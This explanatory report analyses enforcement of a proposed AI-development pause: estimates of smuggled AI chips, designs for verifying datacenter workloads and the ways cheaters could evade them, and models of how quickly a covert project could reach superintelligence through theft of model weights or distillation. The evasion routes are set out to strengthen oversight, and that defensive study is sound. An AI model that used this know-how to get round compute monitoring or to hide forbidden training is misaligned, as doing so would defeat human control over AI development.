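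Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One starts with chips that left lawful channels. Epoch collected allegations from indictments and news investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100e. Megaspeed and a case involving Supermicro employees account for nearly nine-tenths of that. Epoch then reduced the figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling.

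That last step largely determines the answer. Epoch AI's median assumption is that authorities and journalists have detected a quarter of the diverted compute, but it treats 10 to 80 percent as plausible (a footnote gives the upper figure as 60). If the known cases came to 150,000 H100e after the reductions, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 1.5 million at 10 percent. Epoch based the 25 percent partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It expects smuggled chips to be easier to detect than smuggled drugs because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. This reasoning seems sensible, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

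The second method uses counts of chip dealers in China. Selling chips that the United States has restricted is legal there, so dealers can advertise and reporters can count them. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of dealers by a range for annual sales per dealer, about 200 to 12,000 chips in most periods. It then added an estimate for buyers who import chips without a dealer, assuming that dealers handle about 82 percent.

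The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100e and the second about 700,000. Their closeness is encouraging, but some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. Combining the methods gives a lower limit of 290,000, higher than either gives alone (180,000 and 230,000). That extra precision is justified only if the methods' errors are independent, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider.

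Other analysts have reached broadly similar results:

| Estimate | Period | Median H100e | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are not independent, though. ChinaTalk's analyst, Aqib Zakaria, started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI based its count of dealers on the CNAS model. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes smugglers carried more of the newest and fastest chips.

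### The routes

C4ADS, an American non-profit that uses public records to investigate illicit trade, has traced three routes that some of the chips take (Kondi 2026, *Covert Compute*). In the first, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as part of larger contracts with companies that had no credentials for such work. In the second, traders sent 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The third runs through companies with obscure owners, such as Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

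Some of the buyers would obviously interest a government. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) includes a facial-recognition server for Minzu University. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of procurement documents from the Chinese military and concludes that the military is also acquiring advanced American chips.

Kondi found about $15 million worth of purchases and shipments in public records. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers were diverted, over 150 times as much. Public records are therefore useful for learning how smugglers work but are of very little use for estimating how much they move. Kondi thinks the findings almost certainly understate the total.

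A ledger would catch some of these routes more easily than others. Chips shipped from Malaysia to Hong Kong would show up as missing from their last registered address. A university purchase would be visible if the seller had to report the buyer. But a front company might report the location of its chips accurately and still be working for somebody else. To catch this, the ledger would need to record who ultimately owns each company, which is much harder to verify than a serial number.

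American rules already require exporters to trace the final users of their chips, but C4ADS finds that enforcement gaps remain, especially among resellers and distributors. The Commerce Department tightened the rules in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau considers more likely than most countries to be used for diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule also restricts exports to foreign datacenters that rent out large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. Epoch AI's estimate excludes rented compute because the chips never enter China and most such rentals were legal when the estimate was published.

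### Smuggling as a guide to a compute plan

Plan A's estimate seems optimistic given the smuggling figures. Epoch AI estimates that about 480,000 H100e reached China illegally in 2025 alone, which is over 2 percent of the world's compute at the end of that year. If authorities and journalists noticed a quarter of it, the undetected part would still be above 1.4 percent, the top of Plan A's interval. The AI Futures Project in effect assumes that enforcement under a deal would work considerably better than export controls do now.

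American officials today have no right to inspect datacenters in China, and the Chinese government has no obligation to help them. Once a chip is in China, its owner can install it openly. Under Plan A, American auditors could visit Chinese datacenters, and a chip outside an approved site would be illegal in both countries. Dealers could no longer advertise, and a private buyer would have to hide from the Chinese government as well as the American one.

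The comparison is less reassuring if the government is the buyer. Reporters can find smugglers because smugglers have to find customers, but a state project can take one large delivery and keep quiet about it. A Chinese project might not need to smuggle anything, because China makes its own AI chips. A state could understate what its factories produced before inspectors arrived, and the other side would have to reconstruct years of output from records that the state controls. Export controls provide no evidence on how well that reconstruction would work, since they only cover chips that come from abroad.

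Enforcing a compute plan also requires faster detection than prosecution does. Many of Epoch AI's cases became public long after the chips had moved. In the Supermicro case, the indictment that revealed the allegations came long after officials put a hold on shipments. A late discovery is still a success for a prosecutor, but by then the chips might already have finished the training run that the compute plan forbids.

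Scarcity would also make smuggling more profitable. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate for 2025 is three times its estimate for 2024, partly because the United States restricted another Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025. Smuggled servers can sell for up to twice the manufacturer's price. A compute plan would restrict chips far more severely than today's controls do, so more people would risk smuggling them, at least until inspections began to catch the smugglers.

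Past smuggling would also complicate the start of any deal. Sales records list the smuggled chips in Malaysia, Singapore or some other lawful destination, where inspectors would not find them. The ledger would therefore start with a shortfall that could be larger than the whole covert project in Plan A's scenario, even if neither government had hidden any chips. Most of the smuggled chips probably belong to ordinary companies, and many will have worn out by 2029. An amnesty for owners who declare their chips in the first few months would add some of those chips to the ledger. It would also make the remaining gap more informative, because owners who still had not declared their chips would have one less innocent explanation.

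## Checking what approved datacenters run

After counting the chips at an approved datacenter, inspectors still need to check that the chips run only permitted computations, which is called workload verification. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early framework, analysed how governments could enforce training rules by monitoring hardware. Several groups have since worked out detailed designs, mostly on paper or in small experiments.

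These designs affect how much a plan would cost. As David (in Somerville) points out, a government that had switched datacenters off to stop training could switch them back on once it could check what they ran.

Most current work aims to verify that a datacenter runs only approved models and doesn't train anything. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes this inference-only verification from training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Training verification is probably harder, but it would let some training continue. Plan A recommends starting with inference-only checks, and Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into them. The warning seems fair, because Plan A lets companies keep training and would eventually need both kinds of verification.

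An inspector would install the checks in roughly this order, since the later ones depend on the earlier ones:

| Check | What it observes | What it helps to rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory and seals | Equipment, cables and visitors | Undeclared hardware and connections |
| Limits on links between racks | The volume of traffic | Many racks working together on a training run |
| Memory wipes | What a machine's memory holds at one moment | Training progress that builds up over days |
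| Recording and recomputing traffic | Data going in and out | False accounts of what the chips did |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A mathematical proof about a computation | False accounts, without showing anyone the data |

### Inventory and seals

Inspectors start with the building because every other check depends on their knowing about all the cables, disks and antennas in it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes a possible system of checks in which cameras, sensors or guards would continuously monitor who enters, which devices they touch and how the monitoring equipment is wired. Inspectors would examine other components occasionally, in random samples.

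Neither side would trust a chip the other had made, even after inspecting it. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore relies on parts simple enough for both sides to check, such as optical splitters, which are strands of glass fused together so that two parties receive the same signal.

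MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes several levels of inspection. Inspectors could look at most racks from the outside. Opening a server takes it out of service temporarily but can reveal parts such as undeclared hard drives. X-rays show whether a component differs from a known good one, and a laboratory can take a few samples apart completely. If 1 percent of the servers contained undeclared hardware, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, whether the site had 10,000 servers or a million. To reveal tampering with the monitoring equipment, MIRI suggests sealing it with transparent resin full of reflective particles. The auditor records the particles' pattern, which would be very hard to recreate after cutting through the resin.

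The same survey recommends metal enclosures, filters, jammers and sensors to stop data from leaving by routes other than the monitored cables. These would not block every signal, but MIRI thinks they could hold any leak to a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years to leak. MIRI estimates that the materials would cost less than 1 percent of the cluster's price. That estimate comes from three weeks of research and doesn't include the guards and inspectors.

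Physical inspection reveals the layout of the datacenter and its equipment, which companies usually keep secret, but it is probably the most mature of the checks. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies could already use proven technology to build partitioned datacenters with one-way data links. RAND's aim is to protect models from theft, but a treaty inspector could use many of the same features.

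### Limits on the links between racks

Training and inference use a datacenter's network differently. In a large training run, each group of chips processes part of the data and works out how the model should change. The groups then exchange these updates, which can be as large as the model itself, and repeat the process many thousands of times. In inference, the traffic in and out of a rack is mostly prompts and answers. To hinder large training runs while still allowing inference, inspectors could remove the fast network that joins the racks and cap the traffic on the slower one.

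Suppose the model has a trillion parameters of one byte each, so a full update is one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes. With a cap of 10 megabytes a second per rack, sending the update would take 10^12 ÷ 10^7 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. An ordinary 400-gigabit datacenter link would take 20 seconds, and a training rack has dozens of these links.

The real slowdown would be smaller than this comparison implies, because researchers have developed training methods that exchange far less data. Nobody has published good evidence on how well those methods work across thousands of racks, so the effect of a given cap is hard to predict. That effect will probably weaken as the methods improve.

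*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from Lucid Computing, a company that develops verification technology, models a rack with 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At full capacity, the rack would need about 5 or 6 megabytes a second for incoming text, but up to 60 if users sent a lot of images. Lucid therefore sets the cap at 125 megabytes a second. It also limits each rack's memory to what inference needs and sends every request to a random rack, which makes it hard to use racks together. Lucid estimates that under these limits, training a model ten times larger than today's biggest would take at least 350 times as much chip time as usual, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times. Raising the cap tenfold would divide these multiples by ten.

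If the estimate of a 350-fold penalty is right, even this fairly crude check would make covert datacenters the better place to train a very large model. On the earlier estimates, China might have 16.5 million H100e in approved datacenters and 1.5 million hidden. Slowed 350-fold, all the approved chips would train about as fast as 47,000 unrestricted ones, or 3 percent of the hidden stock.

The estimate is very uncertain, though. An AI research tool generated the analysis behind it, and Lucid has not yet built the system or had anyone attack it. Lucid also says that the guarantees are weaker for new training methods and for models no larger than today's. The design therefore suits the MIRI draft poorly, because the draft bans training runs a hundred times smaller than those at the frontier.

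Traffic limits reveal very little to the verifier, who measures only the volume of data and never sees model weights or users' messages. The main burden is on AI companies. If a model needs to search the web or run a program, a separate machine outside the rack has to do it and send back the result as a new request. Lucid thinks most companies could manage this with modest changes to their software, but researchers who experiment directly on the chips would have to work elsewhere.

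### Memory wipes

A rack that cannot send an update could still accumulate one in its memory. Inspectors could prevent this by requiring the operator to regularly erase all of the rack's memory and reload only approved models. The operator would also have to prove the erasure happened, because the inspectors don't trust the machine's own report.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports the first test of a method for checking that a machine's memory has been wiped. The verifier sends the machine a short starting value, from which the machine calculates enough random-looking numbers to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply, which is enough time to look a number up but not to recalculate it. A machine that answers correctly must have stored the numbers, so it has no room for anything else. The operator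 has to wipe all the devices at the same time, since data could otherwise move from one to another.

Amodo Design, an engineering company, first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, and wiped over 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It then measured the speed on a machine with Nvidia H200 chips and scaled the results up to a GB200 tray, one of the units that make up a rack. Wiping the tray's working memory would take about 43 minutes. Wiping its disks as well would take about 24 hours, because they are much slower. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160. Amodo Design corrected its first published figures, which had left out part of a security requirement.

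One reader who works on verification understood the results to mean that more than 100 terabytes would stay unwiped, but Amodo Design expects less than one gigabyte to remain once it has a minimal operating system. The larger figure seems to refer to the disks. A contributor to Plan A suggested keeping disks outside the racks and reloading approved models from a separate store, which would bring the time back to around 43 minutes. They thought filling the memory over the racks' fast internal network might reduce it to a few minutes. Amodo Design is also considering separate storage, as well as wiping the disks in parallel or only partly.

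These times determine whether the check is practical. A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3 percent of a datacenter's working time, while one of 24 hours would leave no time for work. Combined with a traffic limit of 10 megabytes a second, daily wipes would also stop a rack from sending a one-terabyte update, because the rack could send only 864 gigabytes before the next wipe destroyed the update.

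The verifier learns nothing about the operator's models or customers from a wipe, because the two exchange only random numbers. However, the technique is still at an early stage. Amodo Design has not yet timed the questioning phase, and network switches have their own memory, which also needs wiping.

### Recording traffic and recomputing a sample

Traffic limits and wipes make forbidden training slower, but don't show what the chips actually did. For that, the verifier needs a record that the operator cannot change afterwards. In Cankaya's design, it works as follows:

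1. A network tap, a device on the cable into a group of racks, copies the traffic and turns it into hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from some data, and changing the data changes the code. The verifier receives the hashes and the operator keeps the data.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
3. The operator puts the data into an isolated auditing room inside its own datacenter, along with a description of the model and software that produced it.
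4. At least three independent computer systems, one from each side and one from a third party, check the data against the hashes and repeat the computation.
5. If the systems agree, they release a minimal result, such as confirmation that the sample passed.

Missing data counts as a failed test. If the recomputed output differs from the recorded one, the two sides investigate.

Sampling is what makes this affordable. Suppose the verifier rechecks one computation in 1,000, chosen at random. Each forbidden computation has a 99.9 percent chance of escaping, so the chance of catching at least one out of n is 1 − 0.999^n:

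| Forbidden computations | Chance of catching at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

These odds are worse than they look for a state that wants to appear compliant, because it cannot be caught even once. But the calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise a forbidden computation when they recheck it.

By the same formula, if Cankaya's system checks 3,000 random samples and finds nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.1 percent of the records are false. That holds for a datacenter of any size, so large sites take hardly more work to audit than small ones. But in a datacenter with 100,000 H100s, 0.1 percent is equivalent to 100 chips, which could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about four months if they could work together. A verifier enforcing the MIRI draft would therefore want more samples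 or a limit on the size of each computation.

Recomputation also has to reproduce the original output exactly. Chips round numbers as they add them up, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Cankaya argues that an operator can solve this by recording details such as the chip type, the software version and how many requests the chip handled at once. Some AI companies already make their computations exactly repeatable and report little loss of speed, around 5 percent in one case.

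Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. These are targets, since nobody has built it. Many of the parts already exist. For example, the operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Other parts still need work, including a secure way for the systems to raise an alarm when they disagree.

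*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a similar tap on the cable between a whole cluster and the outside world. The tap is meant only to provide reliable evidence of what the cluster did. Deciding whether the work was legal is a separate step, and the paper does not cover the search for undeclared hardware.

### Secrets in the auditing room

Recomputation is the most intrusive of these checks. The verifier outside receives only hashes and results, but the verifier's machine in the auditing room handles model weights, training data and customers' conversations. The operator therefore has to make sure the machine sends out only what both sides agreed to.

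In Cankaya's design, the operator sees an exact copy of every outgoing message, repeats the calculation that produced it, and forwards the message through its own equipment, which removes any information hidden in the timing or shape of the signal. At one kilobit a second, leaking a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but leaking a few pages of text describing a new training method would take about a minute. Cankaya thinks a leak of just a few bits could matter here, and accepts that failed tests could also pass information, so the two sides would need to agree on how many failures to tolerate.

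Experience with nuclear arms control is not very encouraging. Researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states would both trust, and Cankaya reports that they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. They also developed devices that examine a warhead and show inspectors only whether it passed. Checking an AI computation takes much more complicated equipment, so Cankaya compares several machines instead of asking both sides to trust one.

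### Limiting what goes into each output

A verifier could avoid handling secrets by letting the operator do the recomputation on the operator's own hardware. The verifier could not then read the program, and could check only what is visible from outside, such as how much data went in and how long the computation took. Reuter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* that such checks are enough to tell inference from frontier training.

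They call a workload compartmentalized if it splits into pieces, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computation. The operator first commits to a fixed copy of its model and software. It must then be able to reproduce any output from that copy and the small input, within the computation limit. If an output depended on anything else, such as changes the model had picked up the day before, the operator could not reproduce it.

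Ordinary inference passes this test easily. A million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) take up about two megabytes, and an answer depends only on the model and the conversation so far. A training run on a trillion tokens, which is small by current standards, needs a million times as much data and far more computation. Splitting the run into short steps wouldn't make it pass, because each step has to start from the previous step's result. For a large current model, that result is 10 to 20 terabytes of parameters and associated records, or 5 to 10 million times the permitted input.

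The limit on computation also makes sampling much more effective. A model that uses 400 billion parameters for each token needs about 8×10^11 FLOP per token, so a limit of 10^18 FLOP would allow an answer of about a million tokens. A cheat would need a million forbidden pieces of computation, each at the limit, to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the verifier rechecked one piece in 1,000, the chance of missing all of the forbidden ones would be effectively zero. A cheat who stopped after 1,000 pieces would have completed only a thousandth of the run and still faced a 63 percent chance of being caught.

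Reuter and colleagues argue that no datacenter could pass their tests while performing a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed to defeat the tests. This is a strong claim because it covers algorithms that nobody has invented yet. The wide margins make it plausible for standard pre-training, but other researchers have only begun to examine it, and it applies less to the small training runs that the MIRI draft also bans.

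### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing why. A datacenter operator could use one to show that a particular approved model produced a particular answer. The operator publishes a commitment to the model, which works like a hash, and generates a proof for the answer. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the model's parameters, so the two sides no longer need an auditing room that both trust.

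The disadvantage is that proofs take a long time to generate. Cankaya cites a proof system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The same chip could do the original computation in well under a second. In one small experiment with tiny models, the proof took over a million times as long as the computation.

An operator could prove a random sample of its tokens. Even if proving a token took a million times as much compute as generating it, an operator that devoted 0.1 percent of its compute to proofs could prove one token in a billion. If it cheated, it could expect to be caught after about a billion false tokens. Generating that many with the 400-billion-parameter model takes about 8×10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the limit in the MIRI draft. Until recently, most writers on verification considered such proofs impractical,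 but they usually imagined proving everything.

One objection to this calculation was that each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so a proof for one token might have to cover the whole conversation. That could multiply the computation needed by another 10,000. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes newer systems that prove an entire answer at once, which avoids repeating that work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the computation in another way. The operator commits to the intermediate results throughout the model, and the verifier then asks for proofs of a few randomly chosen parts. The researchers applied this to models with up to 70 billion parameters.

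AI companies have begun to work on such proofs too. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system for proving that a response came from the model the provider committed to. Customers could use it to check that they are getting the model they paid for, and Anthropic also mentions using it to check compliance with rules that slow AI development.

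Zero-knowledge proofs have some limits that faster computers will not remove. Most current systems hide a model's parameters but reveal its architecture (how its layers are arranged), which companies also like to keep secret. Programming mistakes in proof systems have let false statements pass. More fundamentally, a proof that an approved model wrote one answer does not show that the datacenter did nothing else, so the verifier still needs taps to record everything the datacenter must explain.

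Proofs about training are further from practical use. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a system in which the developer commits to a plan for the training run and then proves that individual steps followed it. They estimate that a usable prototype would take about three years to build and would slow training by less than 10 percent. They list thirteen unsolved problems, so the three years may be optimistic. They estimate that designing special chips for verification instead would take six to ten years.

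### Telling training from inference

All of these checks are harder to apply if training and inference can't be clearly distinguished. Reinforcement learning, now an important part of training, has a model attempt many tasks, then adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are ordinary inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, which is based on about a week's research, argues that reinforcement learning also needs little communication, so current prototypes for verifying inference would probably be ineffective.

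This is a serious problem for inference-only rules. An approved datacenter could do much of the work behind a new model while running only approved models, and the new model could be adjusted somewhere else. Inspectors would have to check what the outputs were for as well as how the chips produced them. Cankaya suggests that AI systems could screen samples inside the auditing room, but concedes that they would have to make judgement calls and resist attempts to mislead them. A record of past traffic would help, because the verifier could re-examine it later with better software.

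Physical measurements can also distinguish training from permitted inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into an AI chip with a sensor that the chip's owner does not control. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained models, ran them or sat idle, then taught a program to recognize the permitted work without giving it examples of training. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted inference, it detected all 188 training episodes, usually within about three seconds.

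The result depends on what the recording of permitted work includes. If the recording left out idle time, the program raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. But if the operator had been training during the recording, the program could miss later training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would have to supervise each recording, and probably make new ones as operators changed their models.

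### False alarms

Kimpson's program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is good for a single chip, but at the same rate a datacenter with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run would presumably set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms. This approach would fail if false alarms also came in clusters, for example when an operator updated its software everywhere on the same day.

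Recomputation has a similar problem. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of computations a day. If one in a million failed because of a software bug or a cosmic ray, inspectors would have several unexplained failures every day. Treating every failure as cheating would soon destroy the agreement, but accepting every excuse would make cheating easy to explain away. Before the system is used, Cankaya recommends testing it to learn which errors are normal and agreeing on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that end by deciding whether a failure was accidental or deliberate.

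The field has done little adversarial testing, which a review by Amodo Design ranks among its least developed parts. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, which cites that review, describes an 18-month project in which one team builds verification equipment and another tries to defeat it. Until such tests are done, the published detection rates are best read as results against opponents the designers imagined.

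### Audited disclosure by companies

A government that wanted to start sooner could ask AI companies how they use their compute and have an auditor check the answers. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan to slow AI, short of turning the chips off, needs something like this. Otherwise, a company could get around almost any restriction on its research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute.

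A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a procedure with four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the time and, depending on the kind of job, the model, code or data involved.
2. AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs by purpose. The most important category is capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable.
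3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

In one example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 percent to serve customers, while 7 percent sits idle. Regulators could then limit the share used for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping it at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI rapidly accelerates its own development. They say they published their post quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

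The scheme needs no new hardware and reveals only summary figures to the public, although the auditor would need to see much more. Its weakness is that it starts from the company's own logs and from a definition of capabilities research that has many borderline cases. Dean and Larsen think a company with a strong reason to cheat could defeat the basic version. They estimate that, with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even against such a company.

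Whether a 6 percent error is acceptable depends on the rule. If the figure means 6 percent of the company's compute, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research might really be using 21 percent, still far below the 64 percent in the example. The same error would be much too large for a ban on individual training runs, because 6 percent of the compute in a company with a million H100e is 60,000 H100e, enough to finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in under five hours. Audited disclosures could therefore slow an industry whose companies mostly cooperate, but a treaty like the MIRI draft would also need checks on the hardware itself.

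## Estimating what a covert project could build

If inspectors can check what every approved datacenter runs, anyone who wants to do forbidden work has a strong reason to do it at a hidden site, and that reason grows stronger as the checks improve. This is the main argument for treating covert datacenters as the greater worry. Licensing covers only operators who apply, and traffic limits, memory wipes and recomputation all need equipment inside the building.

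A covert project may also have more time. An operator who cheats at an approved datacenter could fail a check on any day, and inspectors know whom to question. Searchers may not know that a covert datacenter exists, and its staff can keep building on what they learn for as long as the plan lasts.

A covert project with few chips might not achieve much. The one in Plan A's scenario has 500,000 H100e. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, these chips could perform 5×10^20 FLOP a second if they had fast links between them. They would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over two days. In *AI 2027*, the fictional leading company uses 4×10^28 FLOP to create its most advanced system, according to a commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The covert project's chips could perform that many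 operations in about two and a half years.

A project of this size could therefore train very large models. It would struggle to work out how to train better ones, because developers use much of their compute for experiments, and a project with far fewer chips can test far fewer ideas.

### How much slower the research would go

*How much slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* estimates this effect with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. "Takeoff", or an intelligence explosion, is a period in which AI systems take over the research into their own successors and speed it up. According to the estimate, a project with a tenth of the research compute would take about 6 times as long to get through it, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. Research compute here covers experiments, AI systems that work as researchers, and the final training runs. The calculation cuts all three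 in the same proportion:

1. A project's capability depends on its effective training compute, E. This is all the compute it has ever put into training, with each FLOP weighted by how efficient the software was at the time. E grows by T × S a year, where T is the yearly training compute and S is the software efficiency.
2. A tenfold cut in T makes E grow ten times more slowly at first. But the project still has its old model and its software keeps improving, so growth partly recovers, until E and S grow at the same relative rate.
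3. From then on, the project advances only as fast as its software does. With fewer experiments, its research effort is lower by some factor r, which is probably less than 10.
4. Software gets harder to improve as researchers use up the easy ideas. To reach a given capability with a tenth of the compute, the smaller project needs software 10/N times as efficient, where N is the overall slowdown. If β measures how quickly the difficulty rises, then N = r × (10/N)^β.

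Solving for N gives N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β)). For example, if r were 3.6 and β were 1, N would be the square root of 36, or 6. The slowdown would be close to r if ideas hardly got harder to find (β near zero), and would approach the full factor of 10 if they got harder very quickly (large β).

Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress, which nobody knows well. The AI Futures Project polled AI researchers to estimate the other important input, how much software research depends on experiments.

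In Plan A's scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e do AI research and development at the start of 2029. A covert project with 500,000 H100e would have 1/200 as much research compute as those 100 million. If each tenfold cut in compute had the same effect as the first, research would slow by a factor of 6^(log10 200), or about 62. The ends of the interval give slowdowns of 18 and 120. The table repeats the calculation for the larger hidden stocks that Plan A's estimates allow.

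| Hidden H100e | Times less than 100 million | Slowdown | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 | 200 | 62 | 18 to 120 |
| 1.5 million | 67 | 26 | 10 to 44 |
| 3 million | 33 | 15 | 7 to 24 |

These figures extrapolate from an estimate made for a tenfold cut, assuming that research effort responds to compute in the same proportion throughout. In the discussion under the post, its author concedes that this might not hold today even over a factor of ten. Simulating a cut two years before AI can fully automate coding lowers the median slowdown from 6 to about 5, which would reduce the extrapolated figure from 62 to 41. The true slowdown could also be larger, because the model treats AI progress as one continuous training run. Real projects sometimes have to start again from scratch, which takes a small project much longer.

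The choice of comparison matters at least as much. The model is of a single company, while the 100 million H100e belong to an industry whose members repeat much of each other's work. If the leading company had a quarter of them, the covert project would have a fiftieth of the compute of its strongest rival, and the slowdown would be about 21 (range 8 to 34).

The time a covert project would need is the slowdown multiplied by the time the work would normally take. In *AI 2040*, the industry would reach superintelligence within about a year if governments did not step in, so the table's slowdowns can be read as years. Astral Codex Ten reports that a covert project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute, or 3 million H100e, would need "somewhere north of a decade" to go through an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. The table gives 15 years for that amount. But a branch of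 the AI Futures Project's scenario in which China runs the smaller project appears to put its superintelligence around 2044, about 14 years after the pause begins. That is shorter than 62 years, and below even the fast end of the table's range for 500,000 H100e.

The most likely reason for the gap is that the covert project in the scenario can read nearly everything that lawful researchers discover, while the simple extrapolation doesn't include that help. The agreement at 3 million is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures come from the same group's modelling. "More than a decade" seems a reasonable central estimate for a project that gets some outside help, but the estimate depends a lot on how much help it gets.

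### What would shorten the time

Stealing a finished model would save the most work at once. A covert project that obtained the weights of the best lawful model would skip all the training behind it and could use copies of it as researchers. Even at a tenth of the efficiency assumed above, 500,000 H100e could run over a million copies of a model that uses 400 billion parameters per token, each generating 50 tokens a second. But those copies would still need chips for their experiments, which are the main bottleneck during takeoff in the forecasting model. Stolen weights would therefore advance the project's starting point much more than they would speed up its later progress.

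Plan A proposes limiting the datacenters' bandwidth so that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and searching people for storage devices when they enter or leave. The bandwidth limit can't apply to all of a commercial datacenter's traffic, because making a one-terabyte model take 20 years to send would leave only about 1.6 kilobytes a second, enough for roughly 16 users who each receive 50 tokens a second. The datacenter would have to apply the limit only to data that inspectors cannot account for, and confirm by recomputation that the rest is genuine model output.

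A state would also try other routes. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes an operation that could last years and involve hackers, recruited insiders, tampered hardware, and analysts who study a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions. The thief might be the government hosting the datacenter, in which case its own police guard the doors and only foreign inspectors have a reason to stop it. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, writes in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that in the scenario, the two governments quickly gain confidence in their defences and resume development in January 2030. They could stay paused for longer if they had doubts, but the plan relies on them eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible.

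A covert project could get part of the same benefit without breaking in anywhere. It could collect a stronger model's outputs through an ordinary customer account and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. A trillion tokens take up about two terabytes, which fits on one disk, and limits on unexplained traffic wouldn't stop them because the datacenter is supposed to send answers to customers. The AI Futures Project proposes to restrict who can use the strongest models, monitor users' requests and have the models refuse requests in high-risk areas. These measures would hinder a customer who asked for help with AI research, but they would probably do less against thousands of accounts that asked ordinary questions to copy the model's general reasoning. Larsen lists how to better limit the gains from distillation as one of the problems that need more work.

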